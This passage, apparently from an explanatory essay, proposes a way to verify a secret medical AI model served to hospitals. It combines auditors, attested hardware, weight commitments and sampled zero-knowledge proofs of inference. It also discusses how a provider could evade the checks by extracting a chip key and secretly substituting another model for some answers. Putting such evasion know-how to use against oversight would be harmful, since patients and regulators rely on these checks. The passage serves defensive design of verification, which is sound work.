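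Existing rules and commitments involve audits more often than proofs. Casper and colleagues cite New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor could perhaps use a proved fairness score as part of its evidence, but the proof wouldn't replace the audit. At the White House in September 2026, the leading AI companies committed to independent external auditors, but this accord is voluntary.

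### A combined arrangement

An auditor, attested hardware and proofs could each do the part of the job they are best at. Suppose a provider wants to offer hospitals a secret medical model:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and system prompts.
2. An auditor works in a secure room at the company. It recomputes the commitment from the weights, the prompts and the secret random number, which confirms that it has the right model.
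3. The auditor tests the model with fresh cases, searches for failures and questions the staff.
4. If satisfied, it signs a statement containing the commitment, the hash of the approved serving program, the permitted uses and an expiry date.
5. An independent keyserver releases the decryption keys only to servers that report the approved hash. The serving program checks the weights and prompts against the commitment.
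6. Hospitals can demand a proof of inference for randomly chosen or disputed answers.

The provider doesn't need to prove its test scores in zero knowledge, because the auditor saw the model and vouches for the results. With FlashProve, step 6 would work reliably only for short conversations, and only if the auditor tests the integer version of the model and the provider serves the same version.

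Proving a small sample of answers is practical. If the service gives a million answers a day and hospitals choose 1,000 of them at random, one GPU could prove those answers in about 2.6 hours at FlashProve's measured speed. If the provider extracted a signing key from a chip and secretly used another model for 1% of answers, these proofs would almost certainly expose it. They would probably miss the substitutions if there were only a few, so in that case the hospitals would still depend mainly on the hardware.

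Neither the hardware nor the proofs can correct an auditor's mistake. If the auditor overlooks a dangerous fault, the hardware and proofs only confirm that every hospital is using the faulty model. A second auditor with separate funding would make such an oversight less likely, and hospitals should report failures to both.

If a serious fault emerges, the auditor can withdraw its statement and the keyserver can stop releasing keys. Servers already running would need a separate instruction to shut down. This would let whoever controls the keys switch off a service that patients depend on. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with checks that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.
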